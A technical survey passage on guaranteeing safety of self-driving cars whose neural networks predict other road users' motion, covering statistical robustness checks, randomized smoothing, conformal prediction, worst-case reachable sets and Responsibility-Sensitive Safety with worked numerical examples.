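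*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes tools for proving that a system containing a neural network is safe. Engineers write the network's specification in the Vehicle language. They then use Marabou to check that the network meets the specification, and a theorem prover, which checks mathematical proofs, to establish that any network meeting it keeps the whole system safe. They can therefore retrain the network without redoing the safety proof, as long as the new network meets the specification.

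However, the argument gives no safety guarantee if a component does not meet its specification. For this reason, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* replaces the network with a table of how often it made each kind of error on recorded data, and computes the probability of an accident from the table. The error rates depend on the conditions in which the data were recorded. TaxiNet, a Boeing network that guides aircraft on taxiways, estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so the paper uses a separate table for each lighting condition.

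## Statistical guarantees for predictors too large to verify

The error table for TaxiNet required only a record of how often the network was wrong, not an analysis of its weights. Statistical methods apply the same idea to motion predictors. They run the predictor many times and draw conclusions from the outputs, so they still work on networks with attention layers and millions of parameters, though more slowly. The conclusions are weaker than a proof because each one leaves out a share of cases or has some chance of being false.

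### A 2018 proposal for drones

In *Toward Verifiable Real-Time Obstacle Motion Prediction for Dynamic Collision Avoidance*, Kurtz and Lin (2018) wanted a guarantee for drones that must avoid moving obstacles. Their predictor is a small LSTM that trains during flight on the obstacle's past movements. It makes each forecast many times with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off, and the spread of the results gives an ellipse around each of the next ten predicted positions.

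They simulated an obstacle moving at random on a grid to estimate how often it stays inside its ellipses. They then used a sequential test, which adds simulated runs until the evidence favours one answer. The test accepted a probability of 0.8 and rejected 0.85. It accepted 0.9 when they added enough noise to the measured positions, probably because noisier data produce larger ellipses.

Kurtz and Lin treat random motion as the worst case because the predictor relies on patterns. But an obstacle that follows a pattern and then breaks it could be even harder to predict. The figure of 0.8 therefore applies to the simulated obstacle, and it could be higher or lower for a real one.

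### TrajPAC: fitting a simple formula to samples

TrajPAC, the 2023 method for pedestrian predictors, checks robustness around one recorded scene. It replaces the network with a linear formula that is accurate only near that scene.

1. Draw K disturbed versions of the recorded tracks at random, moving each coordinate by up to r.
2. Run the predictor on each version and measure the distance D from the predicted path to the reference path.
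3. Fit a formula D̃(X) = a·X + b to these distances, choosing a and b so that the largest error on any sample, λ, is as small as possible. This is a linear program.
4. Find the largest value of D̃ + λ over all allowed disturbances. The formula is linear, so this only requires moving each coordinate to one end of its range.

If that value is below the tolerance, TrajPAC returns "yes". Otherwise it runs the real predictor on the input that is worst according to the formula. If that input or any of the samples breaks the property, TrajPAC returns "no" with a counterexample. If none does, it returns "unknown".

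The guarantee has two parts, which give the method its name: "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" means that the formula may be off by more than λ for a share ε of the disturbed inputs. "Probably" means that there is a chance η that the samples were unrepresentative and even this fails. For m input coordinates, Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of samples has to be at least

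K ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/η) + m + 1).

With ε and η both at 0.01, the guarantee for a pedestrian with four neighbours (80 input coordinates) requires about 17,100 samples. The formula does not include the number of network parameters, and doubling the number of inputs roughly doubles the number of samples. For exact methods, the worst-case amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

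#### What the guarantee leaves uncovered

TrajPAC can return "yes" for a false property of the first toy predictor, whose output spikes to one metre near (0.55, 0.55). With two inputs, the formula gives a sample size of about 1,500. In about 30% of attempts, no sample falls among the inputs that break the half-metre limit, so TrajPAC returns "yes". The PAC guarantee still holds, because those inputs cover only 0.08% of the square and the guarantee allows violations on up to 1%.

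Random samples also cover a space with many dimensions very unevenly. Suppose each of 80 coordinates can move by up to 3 centimetres. The chance that a random disturbance keeps all 80 within 2.5 centimetres is (2.5/3)⁸⁰, about one in two million. So 17,100 samples will almost certainly include no such disturbance, and they will also miss the extreme corners, where an attacker would look. The linear formula fills these gaps, but it is reliable there only if the predictor is close to linear.

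Zhang and colleagues tested four predictors on 15 recorded pedestrians. They allowed changes of 3 centimetres and tolerated forecasts up to 1 metre from the true path (label robustness) or half a metre from the original forecast (pure robustness).

| Predictor | Label robustness: yes / no / unknown | Pure robustness: yes / no / unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 8 / 4 / 3 | 8 / 1 / 6 |
| MemoNet | 11 / 2 / 2 | 14 / 0 / 1 |
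| AgentFormer | 1 / 13 / 1 | 6 / 3 / 6 |
| MID | 5 / 8 / 2 | 13 / 1 / 1 |

The TrajPAC paper also reports attacking Trajectron++ and AgentFormer with projected gradient descent. The attack found no counterexample in any "yes" case, so the paper calls TrajPAC empirically sound. This is fairly weak evidence, because the same attack succeeded in only 6 of the 17 cases where TrajPAC had found that one of these two predictors lacked label robustness. It could easily have missed failures among the "yes" cases too.

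Fitting the formula took about a second, and running the predictor took nearly all the remaining time. Trajectron++ ran at about 52 samples per second, so 10,000 samples took around three minutes. MID is a diffusion model, which builds each path by removing noise in many small steps. Running it on 10,000 samples would have taken about 20 hours, so Zhang and colleagues used fewer.

### Randomized smoothing

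Unlike TrajPAC, which tests the predictor unmodified, randomized smoothing builds a new predictor around it that is easier to give guarantees about. The new predictor makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the original predictor on every noisy copy, and combines the results.

To see why this helps, suppose the noise in each coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the original predictor's output is acceptable for a share p of the noisy copies. If an attacker moves the recorded track by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d, but most of it still overlaps its old position. The worst case is that all the unacceptable copies lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the move. The acceptable share then falls from p to

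Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This share stays at one half or more as long as d is at most

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius. The argument doesn't depend on any property of the network, so it applies to a transformer as well as to a network with five neurons.

#### The radius in TrajRS

TrajRS (Zhang et al., June 2026) counts a noisy copy as acceptable if the best predicted path is within the tolerance of the true one. A stricter version requires a statistical test to show that at least 99% of the paths are within that tolerance.

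They cannot measure p exactly, so they use a lower limit. Suppose all of 1,000 noisy copies are acceptable, with σ = 0.3 metres and a significance level of α = 0.001. This does not prove that p is 1, because a predictor with a slightly lower p could also pass all 1,000 tests by luck. A two-sided confidence interval puts half of α at each end, so the lower limit solves p¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.0005. This gives

p ≥ 0.9924,  Φ⁻¹(0.9924) ≈ 2.43,  R ≈ 0.3 × 2.43 ≈ 0.73 metres.

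The largest radius in the published results for this setting is also 0.73. The paper describes a one-sided limit, which would give 0.74, so the program probably used a two-sided one. The difference is harmless because the smaller radius is more conservative.

No predictor could get a radius above 0.73 in this test, however robust it was. If the test used 10,000 copies and all were acceptable, the maximum would rise to 0.95. For one recorded pedestrian, smoothed Trajectron++ and MID reached the 0.73 maximum at every tolerance from 2 to 5 metres. At a tolerance of 3 metres, AgentFormer had a radius of 0.25 and MemoNet had 0.17.

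TrajPAC had found MemoNet robust for the same pedestrian with a tolerance of 1 metre. The two results are compatible, because TrajPAC moved each coordinate by at most 3 centimetres and scored only the best of 20 paths, while TrajRS added much larger noise and counted nearly all the paths. A ranking of predictors by robustness can therefore change with the size of the disturbance and the definition of robustness.

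The radius limits the Euclidean norm of the change across all coordinates. A 0.73-metre change spread evenly over the 80 coordinates of a pedestrian and four neighbours moves each coordinate by about 8 centimetres.

The theorem guarantees only that, after any disturbance within R, at least half of the noisy copies still give acceptable forecasts. TrajRS returns a representative path chosen from all the forecasts and checks that this path is acceptable for the recorded track, but the theorem does not bound how far the path moves when the track changes. The calculation also requires the true future, which a car does not have while driving.

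#### Limits a car could compute on the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, avoid that problem for predictors that output a single path. They take the median of each predicted coordinate over the noisy runs. For any disturbance up to R, this median stays between two quantiles of the original runs, at the levels

Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ).

With R = 0.1 and σ = 0.2 metres, the levels are 31% and 69%. If 69% of the noisy runs put the pedestrian less than 4.6 metres to the east, no disturbance within R can move the median beyond 4.6 metres. This bound does not depend on the pedestrian's true path. With 100 noisy runs, the smoothed version of the EqMotion predictor took less than a tenth of a second per forecast on one graphics card.

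The table gives final displacement errors in metres. The last column is the largest distance between the true final position and any point within the certified limits.

| Predictor | Original error | Smoothed error | Certified worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 |

D-Pool was the least accurate after smoothing but had the best worst-case result. The limits are wide given how small the disturbances are. A disturbance of 0.1 metres spread over nine positions is only about 2 centimetres per coordinate. A neighbouring pedestrian fell inside the certified region in 49% to 57% of scenes, while the predicted paths collided with a neighbour in about 10%. A planner that avoided the whole region would have conflicts in about half of the scenes.

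Bahari and colleagues narrowed the limits by filtering the noise out of each copy before passing it to the predictor. At a final error of 1.2 metres, the filter reduced the half-width of EqMotion's certified region from 1.20 to 0.78 metres.

They describe their bounds as guaranteed and criticise TrajPAC for being probabilistic, but their published code estimates the quantiles from 100 runs without allowing for sampling error. In the example above, the upper limit would be roughly the 69th smallest of 100 values. To be 99.9% sure of covering the true quantile, it would have to be about the 84th smallest. TrajRS does correct for sampling error.

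#### The cost in accuracy

For TrajRS, the effect of smoothing on accuracy depends heavily on the predictor. These are average displacement errors in metres for the best of 20 paths.

| Noise level | Trajectron++ | AgentFormer | MID | MemoNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original predictor) | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| σ = 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
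| σ = 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| σ = 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

MemoNet's error nearly triples at the highest noise level, while Trajectron++ and MID improve slightly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to combining the runs by grouping all the paths into 20 clusters, which discards erratic ones. The clusters probably also cover the possible futures more evenly than 20 random paths would, so one of them is more likely to be close to the actual path.

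The results of smoothing vary just as much for vehicle predictors. Schumann and colleagues smoothed Trajectron++ on the German roundabouts by adding noise of 25 centimetres to the positions. The error under attack fell from 4.989 to 1.405 metres, but the error on ordinary tracks rose from 0.116 to 0.341 metres. Adding noise to the acceleration and steering instead, at a level meant to match a position noise of 1 metre, raised the error under attack to 10.604 metres. When they also trained the predictor with acceleration and steering noise, at the lowest level, the errors were 0.376 metres on ordinary tracks and 0.487 metres under attack. They measured these improvements by experiment and left calculating guarantees to future work.

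All of these guarantees apply only to the smoothed predictor. In the toy example, averaging over noise with σ = 0.1 reduces the one-metre spike to less than 2 centimetres, well within the half-metre limit that the original network still breaks. The certificate therefore does not cover a car that runs the original network to save time. Smoothing can also remove correct reactions, such as a narrow but justified response to a driver who has just begun to brake.

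### Conformal prediction

TrajPAC and randomized smoothing deal with disturbances to recorded tracks. Conformal prediction instead draws a region around the forecast and guarantees how often the other road user will end up inside it. No analysis of the network's weights can prove this property, which is called coverage.

The method needs recorded scenes that were not used in training, called calibration scenes. For each one, an engineer measures the forecast's error, for example the distance between the predicted and true positions after three seconds. The engineer then uses these n errors to decide how large a circle to draw around the next forecast.

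The answer comes from ranking. Add the unknown error of the new scene to the n known ones and sort all n + 1 from smallest to largest. If the new scene is no different in kind from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n + 1). To make this at least 1 − δ, the engineer chooses

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The new error is among the k smallest of all n + 1 exactly when it is no larger than the kth smallest calibration error (leaving ties aside), so that error becomes the radius of the circle.

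With n = 999 and δ = 0.05, k is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. If the 950th smallest error is 2.1 metres, a circle of radius 2.1 metres around the next forecast contains the true position with a probability of at least 95%. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also gives an upper bound on this probability of 1 − δ + 1/(n + 1), here 95.1%, if the errors vary continuously, so the circle is hardly larger than a 95% guarantee requires.

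The predictor can be any program. A poor one has large calibration errors and so gets a large circle, but the 95% guarantee still holds. Because k cannot exceed n, a 95% guarantee requires at least 19 calibration scenes, and a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999.

#### An average over calibration sets

The 95% is an average over all the sets of calibration scenes that an engineer might have collected. If the collected set has too few difficult scenes, the circle will be too small for as long as the car uses it. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, using an image classifier, 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90%. Coverage averaged 90.1% over 1,000 repetitions, but only 54.7% of the calibration sets reached 90%.

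A larger radius fixes this. For confidence 1 − β in the set actually collected, one of their corrections raises the level from 1 − δ to

1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)).

With 999 scenes and β = 0.1, the level rises from 95% to 98.4%, and the radius becomes the 984th smallest error instead of the 950th. An exact calculation gives a smaller radius, at about the 959th smallest error. Anyone certifying a car would want this stronger guarantee, because the car's radius comes from a single calibration set, not an average over many.

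#### From one moment to a whole path

A guarantee for the circle at three seconds doesn't cover other moments. Suppose a path has 12 steps, each with its own 95% circle. If misses at different steps never coincide, the road user falls outside one of the circles on 12 × 5% = 60% of paths. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) calibrates each step separately in this way for highway traffic, so its regions grow with time but have no guarantee for the whole path.

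The simplest fix, which *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) describes for a robot that balances on a ball, is to divide the allowed failure probability equally among the steps. With 12 steps, each gets δ = 0.05/12, and the radius becomes the 996th smallest of 999 errors. If the errors in each direction followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the radius would grow from about 2.4 to 3.3 metres, making the circle almost two lanes wide. Real prediction errors often have more extreme values than a bell curve, which would increase the radius further.

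A less wasteful approach gives each calibration scene a single score, such as

S = max over t of (dₜ / wₜ),

where dₜ is the error at step t and wₜ is a typical error at that step, fixed in advance. If the 950th smallest score is 1.8, a circle of radius 1.8wₜ at every step contains the whole path with a probability of at least 95%. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) takes the maximum over several objects as well as several times, and gives a scene an infinite score if a required forecast is missing. The paper notes that the result does not cover the moments between the chosen times. Nor does it guarantee that the robot can actually find a way around all the regions.

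*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a third approach on nuPlan, a dataset of real driving. It splits the calibration data in two, using one half to estimate how large the errors are at each step and the other to estimate how errors at different steps occur together. If a forecast that is wrong at two seconds is usually also wrong at three, the prediction regions can be smaller than if the errors were unrelated.

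They also measure errors along the road and across it separately, which suits traffic better than a circular region because a sideways error can matter much more. However, when a predictor gives several paths, they take the smallest error in each direction independently. The two smallest errors may come from different paths, so the other car could end up outside the region around every path even though both errors are small.

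Choosing the shape of the region also takes data. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) compares circles, ellipses and groups of ellipses around a vehicle's predicted position, using half a second of past motion. All the methods met their target in each of 500 calibration runs, and the lowest coverage was 95.4%. But one standard method had only a quarter of its calibration data left to set the region's size. Its coverage varied more from run to run, so it needed much higher average coverage to reach the same confidence.

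### When new traffic differs from the recordings

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new scene was equally likely to appear anywhere among the old ones. Driving can violate this assumption in several ways.

An engineer can cut hundreds of scenes from one minute of recorded traffic, but those scenes overlap and contain the same few drivers. If 999 scenes come from only 20 cars, the data are closer to 20 independent examples than to 999, and the 950th smallest error is a much less reliable bound on future errors than it seems.

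Average coverage can also hide poor coverage in one type of scene. If 80% of scenes are on straight roads and the rest are at junctions, a circle that contains the true position in 99% of straight-road scenes but only 79% of junction scenes still averages 95%. Shu and colleagues therefore calibrate each type of scene separately. Each type then needs its own data, and the car has to recognise which type of scene it is in.

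#### How the car's own behaviour breaks the assumption

Suppose engineers collect calibration errors while the self-driving car always waits at the junction. Approaching drivers have no reason to react to it, so they are easy to predict and the circles are small. A planner that uses these small circles pulls out more often. Approaching drivers then brake or change lane, and the forecasts get worse where the car relies on them. Recalibrating with data from these encounters would enlarge the circles, so the car would pull out less often and the other drivers' behaviour would change again.

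Even if nobody reacts, the forecast may be wrong more often when the car pulls out, because the car does so only when the predicted regions leave its path clear. Coverage of 95% allows 50 misses in 1,000 scenes. If the car pulls out in 200 of those scenes and all 50 misses are among them, the forecast is wrong a quarter of the times the car pulls out.

#### Repairs for changed conditions

Long and colleagues allow for a limited amount of change. They assume that errors in the new conditions may all grow by up to η, and that a further share ρ of them may change by any amount. The radius is then the calibration error at the level

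1 − δ + ρ + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)),

plus η. With 999 scenes, δ = 0.05, β = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and η = 0.2 metres, this is the 994th smallest error plus 20 centimetres. With ρ = 0.02, the level exceeds 100% and no finite circle is large enough. A small allowance for change can therefore use up all the available data.

They tested the method on photographs with added noise, blur or fog, again with a target of 90%. As random noise increased from mild to severe, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell from 87% to 50%. With mild motion blur, the correction raised coverage from 87.4% to 96.0%, but it also raised the typical number of labels per prediction from 1.8 to 6.8. The correction maintained its guarantee only at the two mildest of five levels. They also tested vehicle predictions on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, using circular prediction regions. A variant that adds a fixed distance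 to the radius, instead of raising the level for sampling error, gave the smallest regions of the methods that allow for change.

All of these corrections require knowing η and ρ in advance. An engineer moving a car from Phoenix to a German city doesn't know either number without collecting data there, and with enough local data, recalibrating would be simpler.

Shu and colleagues suggest doing this continuously. Roadside sensors would record where vehicles really went, and the system would use these paths to update the regions. They have not tested the idea in practice.

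In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) adapt a network to new conditions without labelled data. The network predicts from camera images whether a vehicle will stay safe, and adaptation substantially reduced its false positives in those conditions. They tested it in simulations and on small model cars, but did not test predictions of other road users. An adapted network needs fresh calibration, because the ranking argument requires the same predictor for the old scenes and the new one.

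### Why 95% per scene is far from enough

If a car meets 200 road users in an hour, with 95% coverage for each, about ten of them would leave their predicted regions. Most of these misses would be harmless, because the road user moves away from the car or the car has time to adjust. But at ten misses an hour, a car that drives for thousands of hours cannot rely on every miss being harmless.

Several road users at once make this worse. Kurtz and Lin prove that if each obstacle stays in its region with probability θ, and the car can always find a speed and direction that avoid the regions, the chance of a collision with any of N obstacles is at most

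1 − θᴺ.

With θ at 0.95, this limit is 23% for five obstacles and 64% for twenty. Their own predictor passed in simulation with θ at 0.8, which raises the limit for five obstacles to 67%. The formula assumes that misses are independent, which is doubtful in traffic, where several drivers may swerve around the same fallen load. Adding up the individual miss probabilities gives a limit that holds without this assumption, which is 25% for five obstacles with θ at 0.95.

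Making new forecasts several times a second helps only if errors do not persist from one forecast to the next. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup minutes apart, which suggests that errors sometimes do persist. Engineers therefore cannot treat successive forecasts of the same vehicle as independent.

For a target of one miss in a million encounters, conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 calibration scenes, and with that minimum the radius is the largest error in any of them. To be 90% confident that the radius from the particular set collected meets the target, the engineer needs about 2.3 million. The scenes must be independent and typical of the traffic the car will meet, and the engineer must recompute the errors on all of them for each new version of the predictor. The resulting circle would have to cover the worst-predicted manoeuvre in the collection, so it may not be much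 smaller than the area the other car could physically reach.

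## Proving safety from bounds on what other road users can do

An engineer can also compute the whole area another car could physically reach, using only its position, its speed, and limits on how hard it can accelerate, brake and turn. This calculation doesn't use a forecast, so the size of the predictor doesn't matter. The guarantee is that whatever the other car does within those limits, the self-driving car can manoeuvre to avoid it.

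### Leaving the predictor unverified

The simplex architecture combines a controller that nobody can verify with a simple safety controller and a switch that chooses between them. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare it to a driving instructor's car with a second set of brakes, where the student can drive as long as the instructor can still step in. Always using the safety controller would be safe but slow, so the switch should hand over to it as late as is safe.

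Musau and colleagues tested the design on one-tenth-scale racing cars. Their program computes the car's reachable set, meaning every state it could reach over a short period under the unverified controller's latest command. If this set touches an obstacle or the opponent's reachable set, the safety controller takes over. However, the guarantee relies on a forecast that the opponent will keep its speed and direction, so an opponent that swerves can invalidate it.

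The checked layer therefore has to allow for everything the other car might do. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour supplies a planned path and a fail-safe path. The planned path only has to be drivable and legal, so it can rely on forecasts to make the journey quick and comfortable. The fail-safe path must stay clear of every position other road users could occupy under worst-case assumptions. A bad forecast can then cause an uncomfortable stop, but the car still has its fail-safe path.

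The same arrangement works with even less trustworthy components. In *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a large language model reads a description of the traffic and ranks possible actions, such as stopping in the current lane. A program then checks the actions against traffic rules and the positions of other vehicles, and the car takes the highest-ranked one that passes. If none passes, or the model doesn't answer in time, the car follows a fail-safe path. Lin and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on the predictions used for other vehicles. They tested the system with most-likely forecasts and with worst-case sets, and only the worst-case sets cover unexpected manoeuvres.

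### Set-based prediction

Set-based prediction computes every position another road user could reach under stated limits. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) gives an example with a car driving at about 30 m/s towards a no-passing sign.

They begin with the measurements, which may be off by 0.1 metres in position and 0.1 m/s in speed. The car can accelerate at up to 9 m/s² in any of four directions: forwards, backwards, left or right. After t seconds, the farthest it can be along the road is

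0.1 + 30.1t + ½·9·t² metres.

After one second, the car is therefore between 25.3 and 34.7 metres ahead, and up to 4.7 metres to either side of where it started.

The sets also have to cover the time between these moments. If two cars drive towards each other, each at 30 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 12 metres in 0.2 seconds, so they could pass through each other between two checks. Kochdumper and Bak compute a set for each whole interval of 0.05 seconds. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) instead draws a rectangle around the sets for two consecutive moments.

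The road and the traffic rules then narrow the set. In the example, the car must stay on the road, and from 22 metres onwards it must also stay in its own lane. The simplest method cuts the forbidden areas out of the set. Kochdumper and Bak also remove motions that are legal so far but certain to break a rule later. For instance, a car in the overtaking lane just before the sign may be moving sideways too fast to get back in time. The smaller set still contains every motion a law-abiding driver could make.

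### A fail-safe manoeuvre at every step

At every moment of the journey, the self-driving car needs a manoeuvre that avoids these sets. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) achieves this by induction. The car starts with a verified fail-safe manoeuvre and accepts a new plan only if the plan leaves it with another such manoeuvre at the next step. If no new plan passes, the car carries out the manoeuvre it already has.

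Suppose the self-driving car is approaching the junction at 10 m/s and has to cross a lane in which another car is coming. It can brake at 6 m/s², so it can stop within 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 metres. It makes a new plan every half second and travels 5 metres between plans.

- **20 metres before the lane.** Driving on for half a second and then braking takes 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 metres. The car would stop in time, so it drives on.
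- **15 metres before the lane.** The same 13.3 metres still fit, so it drives on again.
- **10 metres before the lane.** Another half second at this speed would make it impossible to stop in time. The car brakes, using the manoeuvre it verified half a second ago, and stops 1.7 metres short of the lane.

The self-driving car doesn't need to stop if it can prove that it will be across before the other car arrives. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the self-driving car is 4.5 metres long, so it has to travel 10 + 3.5 + 4.5 = 18 metres, which takes 1.8 seconds. If the other car is travelling at 15 m/s and accelerates at 8 m/s², it covers 40 metres in that time. The self-driving car can therefore cross if the other car is more than 40 metres away. If it instead relied on a forecast that the other car will keep its speed, the limit would be 27 metres, so the guarantee requires 13 metres of extra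 gap.

This proof holds even if the predictor is confidently wrong. For the car that edged out of a driveway in Las Vegas, a worst-case set would have included both stopping and driving on, so the robotaxi would have needed a fail-safe manoeuvre that worked in both cases.

The proof needs a safe final state. Stopping before a junction usually qualifies, unlike stopping in a motorway lane. Even at the junction, another driver could hit the stationary car from behind. Lin and colleagues therefore aim for what they call legal safety, meaning that the self-driving car never causes a violation of the traffic rules. The sets must also start from the actual positions of other road users. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the car computes no set for that cyclist.

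### Why worst-case sets make a car over-cautious

Worst-case sets grow quickly with time. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s may be assumed to accelerate and brake at up to 8 m/s² and never reverse. At full acceleration it covers 15t + 4t² metres in t seconds, while under full braking it stops after 1.9 seconds and 14 metres.

| Time | Nearest possible position | Farthest possible position | Span |
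|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 11 m | 19 m | 8 m |
| 2 seconds | 14 m | 46 m | 32 m |
| 3 seconds | 14 m | 81 m | 67 m |

These figures are for a single point on the car, so its length has to be added. The car can also turn. If its total acceleration is at most 8 m/s² in any direction, it can be up to 4 metres from where it would have been at constant velocity after one second, and up to 36 metres after three. This limit holds whichever way the vehicle points, so it also covers a pickup being towed backwards at an angle.

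A planner that has to avoid a 67-metre stretch of road will often find no safe path. A comfortable fail-safe manoeuvre makes this worse because it takes longer, and the sets have to cover the whole manoeuvre. A self-driving car at 15 m/s stops in 1.9 seconds if it brakes at 8 m/s², but in 5 seconds at 3 m/s². *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* notes that gentler fail-safe paths need longer predictions, and that overly long predictions make the car too conservative.

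Further assumptions shrink the set. The table shows the same car after three seconds.

| Assumption about the other car | Possible positions | Span |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits only | 14 to 81 m | 67 m |
| It never exceeds 20 m/s | 14 to 58 m | 44 m |
| It also never brakes harder than 4 m/s² | 27 to 58 m | 31 m |
| It intends to keep its speed, to within 1 m/s² either way | 40.5 to 49.5 m | 9 m |

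The last set is small enough to plan around, but it depends on a forecast of the driver's intention. If the driver brakes hard, the car will be outside the set and the proof will no longer apply.

Some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. A car waiting in a driveway 2 metres from the road could reach the lane in 0.7 seconds by accelerating at 8 m/s². Without a rule that such cars give way, a self-driving car would have to slow down for every occupied driveway. But the rule would also have removed from the set the movement that led to the Las Vegas collision.

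### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The sets described so far treat the other car's movements as fixed in advance, while the self-driving car follows a single escape path. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability also accounts for the self-driving car's ability to keep reacting. It models the encounter as a pursuit game in which the other driver tries to cause a collision and the self-driving car tries to avoid one.

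Let z describe the state of both cars and let l(z) be the distance between them, measured so that it is zero or less in a collision. The value V(z) is the smallest distance that will occur if the self-driving car does its best to avoid a collision and the other car does its best to cause one. If V(z) is positive, the self-driving car can always avoid a collision. The states where V(z) is zero or less form the backward reachable tube, from which the other car can force a collision. The calculation also gives the best evasive action for each state.

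*Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes two cars with five numbers: their relative position (two numbers), relative heading and two speeds. The program computes V on a grid, and even 50 values per number would give about 300 million grid points. The calculation takes hours, so a car has to look up stored results while driving. As with exact network verification, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

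To make the tubes smaller, Li and colleagues sorted about 4,300 predicted driver actions into six driving modes, including braking, turning left and driving round a roundabout. Each mode has its own limits on acceleration and turning, and its own stored tube. When the other car is predicted to turn left, the self-driving car uses the smaller left-turn tube. If the predicted action fits no mode, it uses a tube based on the other car's physical limits. In simulation this largely avoided collisions while interfering less with normal driving. But the guarantee becomes probabilistic, because a driver who appears to be turning left may do something else.

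*Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) shrinks the reachable set by discarding unlikely behaviour. It treats roughly the most unusual 20% of recorded paths as outliers, and discarding more than that shrank the set almost linearly. But the discarded paths come from drivers who behave unexpectedly, and those drivers are a large part of the reason for having a safety layer.

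### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for self-driving cars that replaces large reachable sets with short formulas. Intel and Mobileye were using it in their test fleet by 2019. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to its logic, each rule has a safety condition and a proper response. The condition specifies how much room a car needs, and the response is what the car must do when it no longer has that room.

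The best-known rule concerns following another car. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, give the minimum gap as

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the self-driving car, which is behind, and v_f is the speed of the car in front. The self-driving car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at a. It can then brake at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at B at most.

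Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The self-driving car covers 7.5 + 0.4 metres before it responds and 34.0 metres while braking. The car in front stops after 14.1 metres. The gap therefore has to be

7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 metres.

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that RSS classes a situation as dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthways and sideways. This allows cars in neighbouring lanes to drive side by side.

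#### Criticisms and replies

The proof depends on values that a car often cannot determine. Koopman and colleagues point out that the braking of the car in front depends on its tyres, any later changes to its brakes, and the strength of the driver's leg. Most cars are not designed to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some on public roads probably can. The self-driving car's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. Slopes also affect braking, and in a bend the tyres use part of their grip for turning, which leaves less for braking. The required gap in the example is very sensitive to such changes.

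| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 28 m |
| 10% downhill slope, which costs both cars about 1 m/s² of braking | 37 m |
| The self-driving car has to brake on packed snow, at b = 2 m/s² | 62 m |
| The car in front never brakes harder than B = 2 m/s² | 0 m |

The zero in the last row is wrong because the formula compares only the places where the two cars come to rest. With B = 2, the car in front takes 56 metres to stop and the self-driving car takes only 42, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But during the half-second response, the self-driving car speeds up to 16.5 m/s while the other slows to 14. The self-driving car keeps closing in for another 1.25 seconds, until the speeds are equal. By then it has gained 2.2 metres, so the cars would collide if they started 1 metre apart.

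Koopman and colleagues found and corrected this problem. Their version also computes how much the gap shrinks before the speeds become equal, and uses the larger distance. In this example it requires 2.2 metres. One of the three authors worked at Intel, and the paper came out of a joint project to test and improve RSS.

To deal with uncertain road conditions, they propose dividing them into small classes, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and proving safety in each. The car can then follow closely on a dry road without using the limits for ice. The theorem holds within each class, but the car may identify the wrong class, and the probability of that has to be estimated separately.

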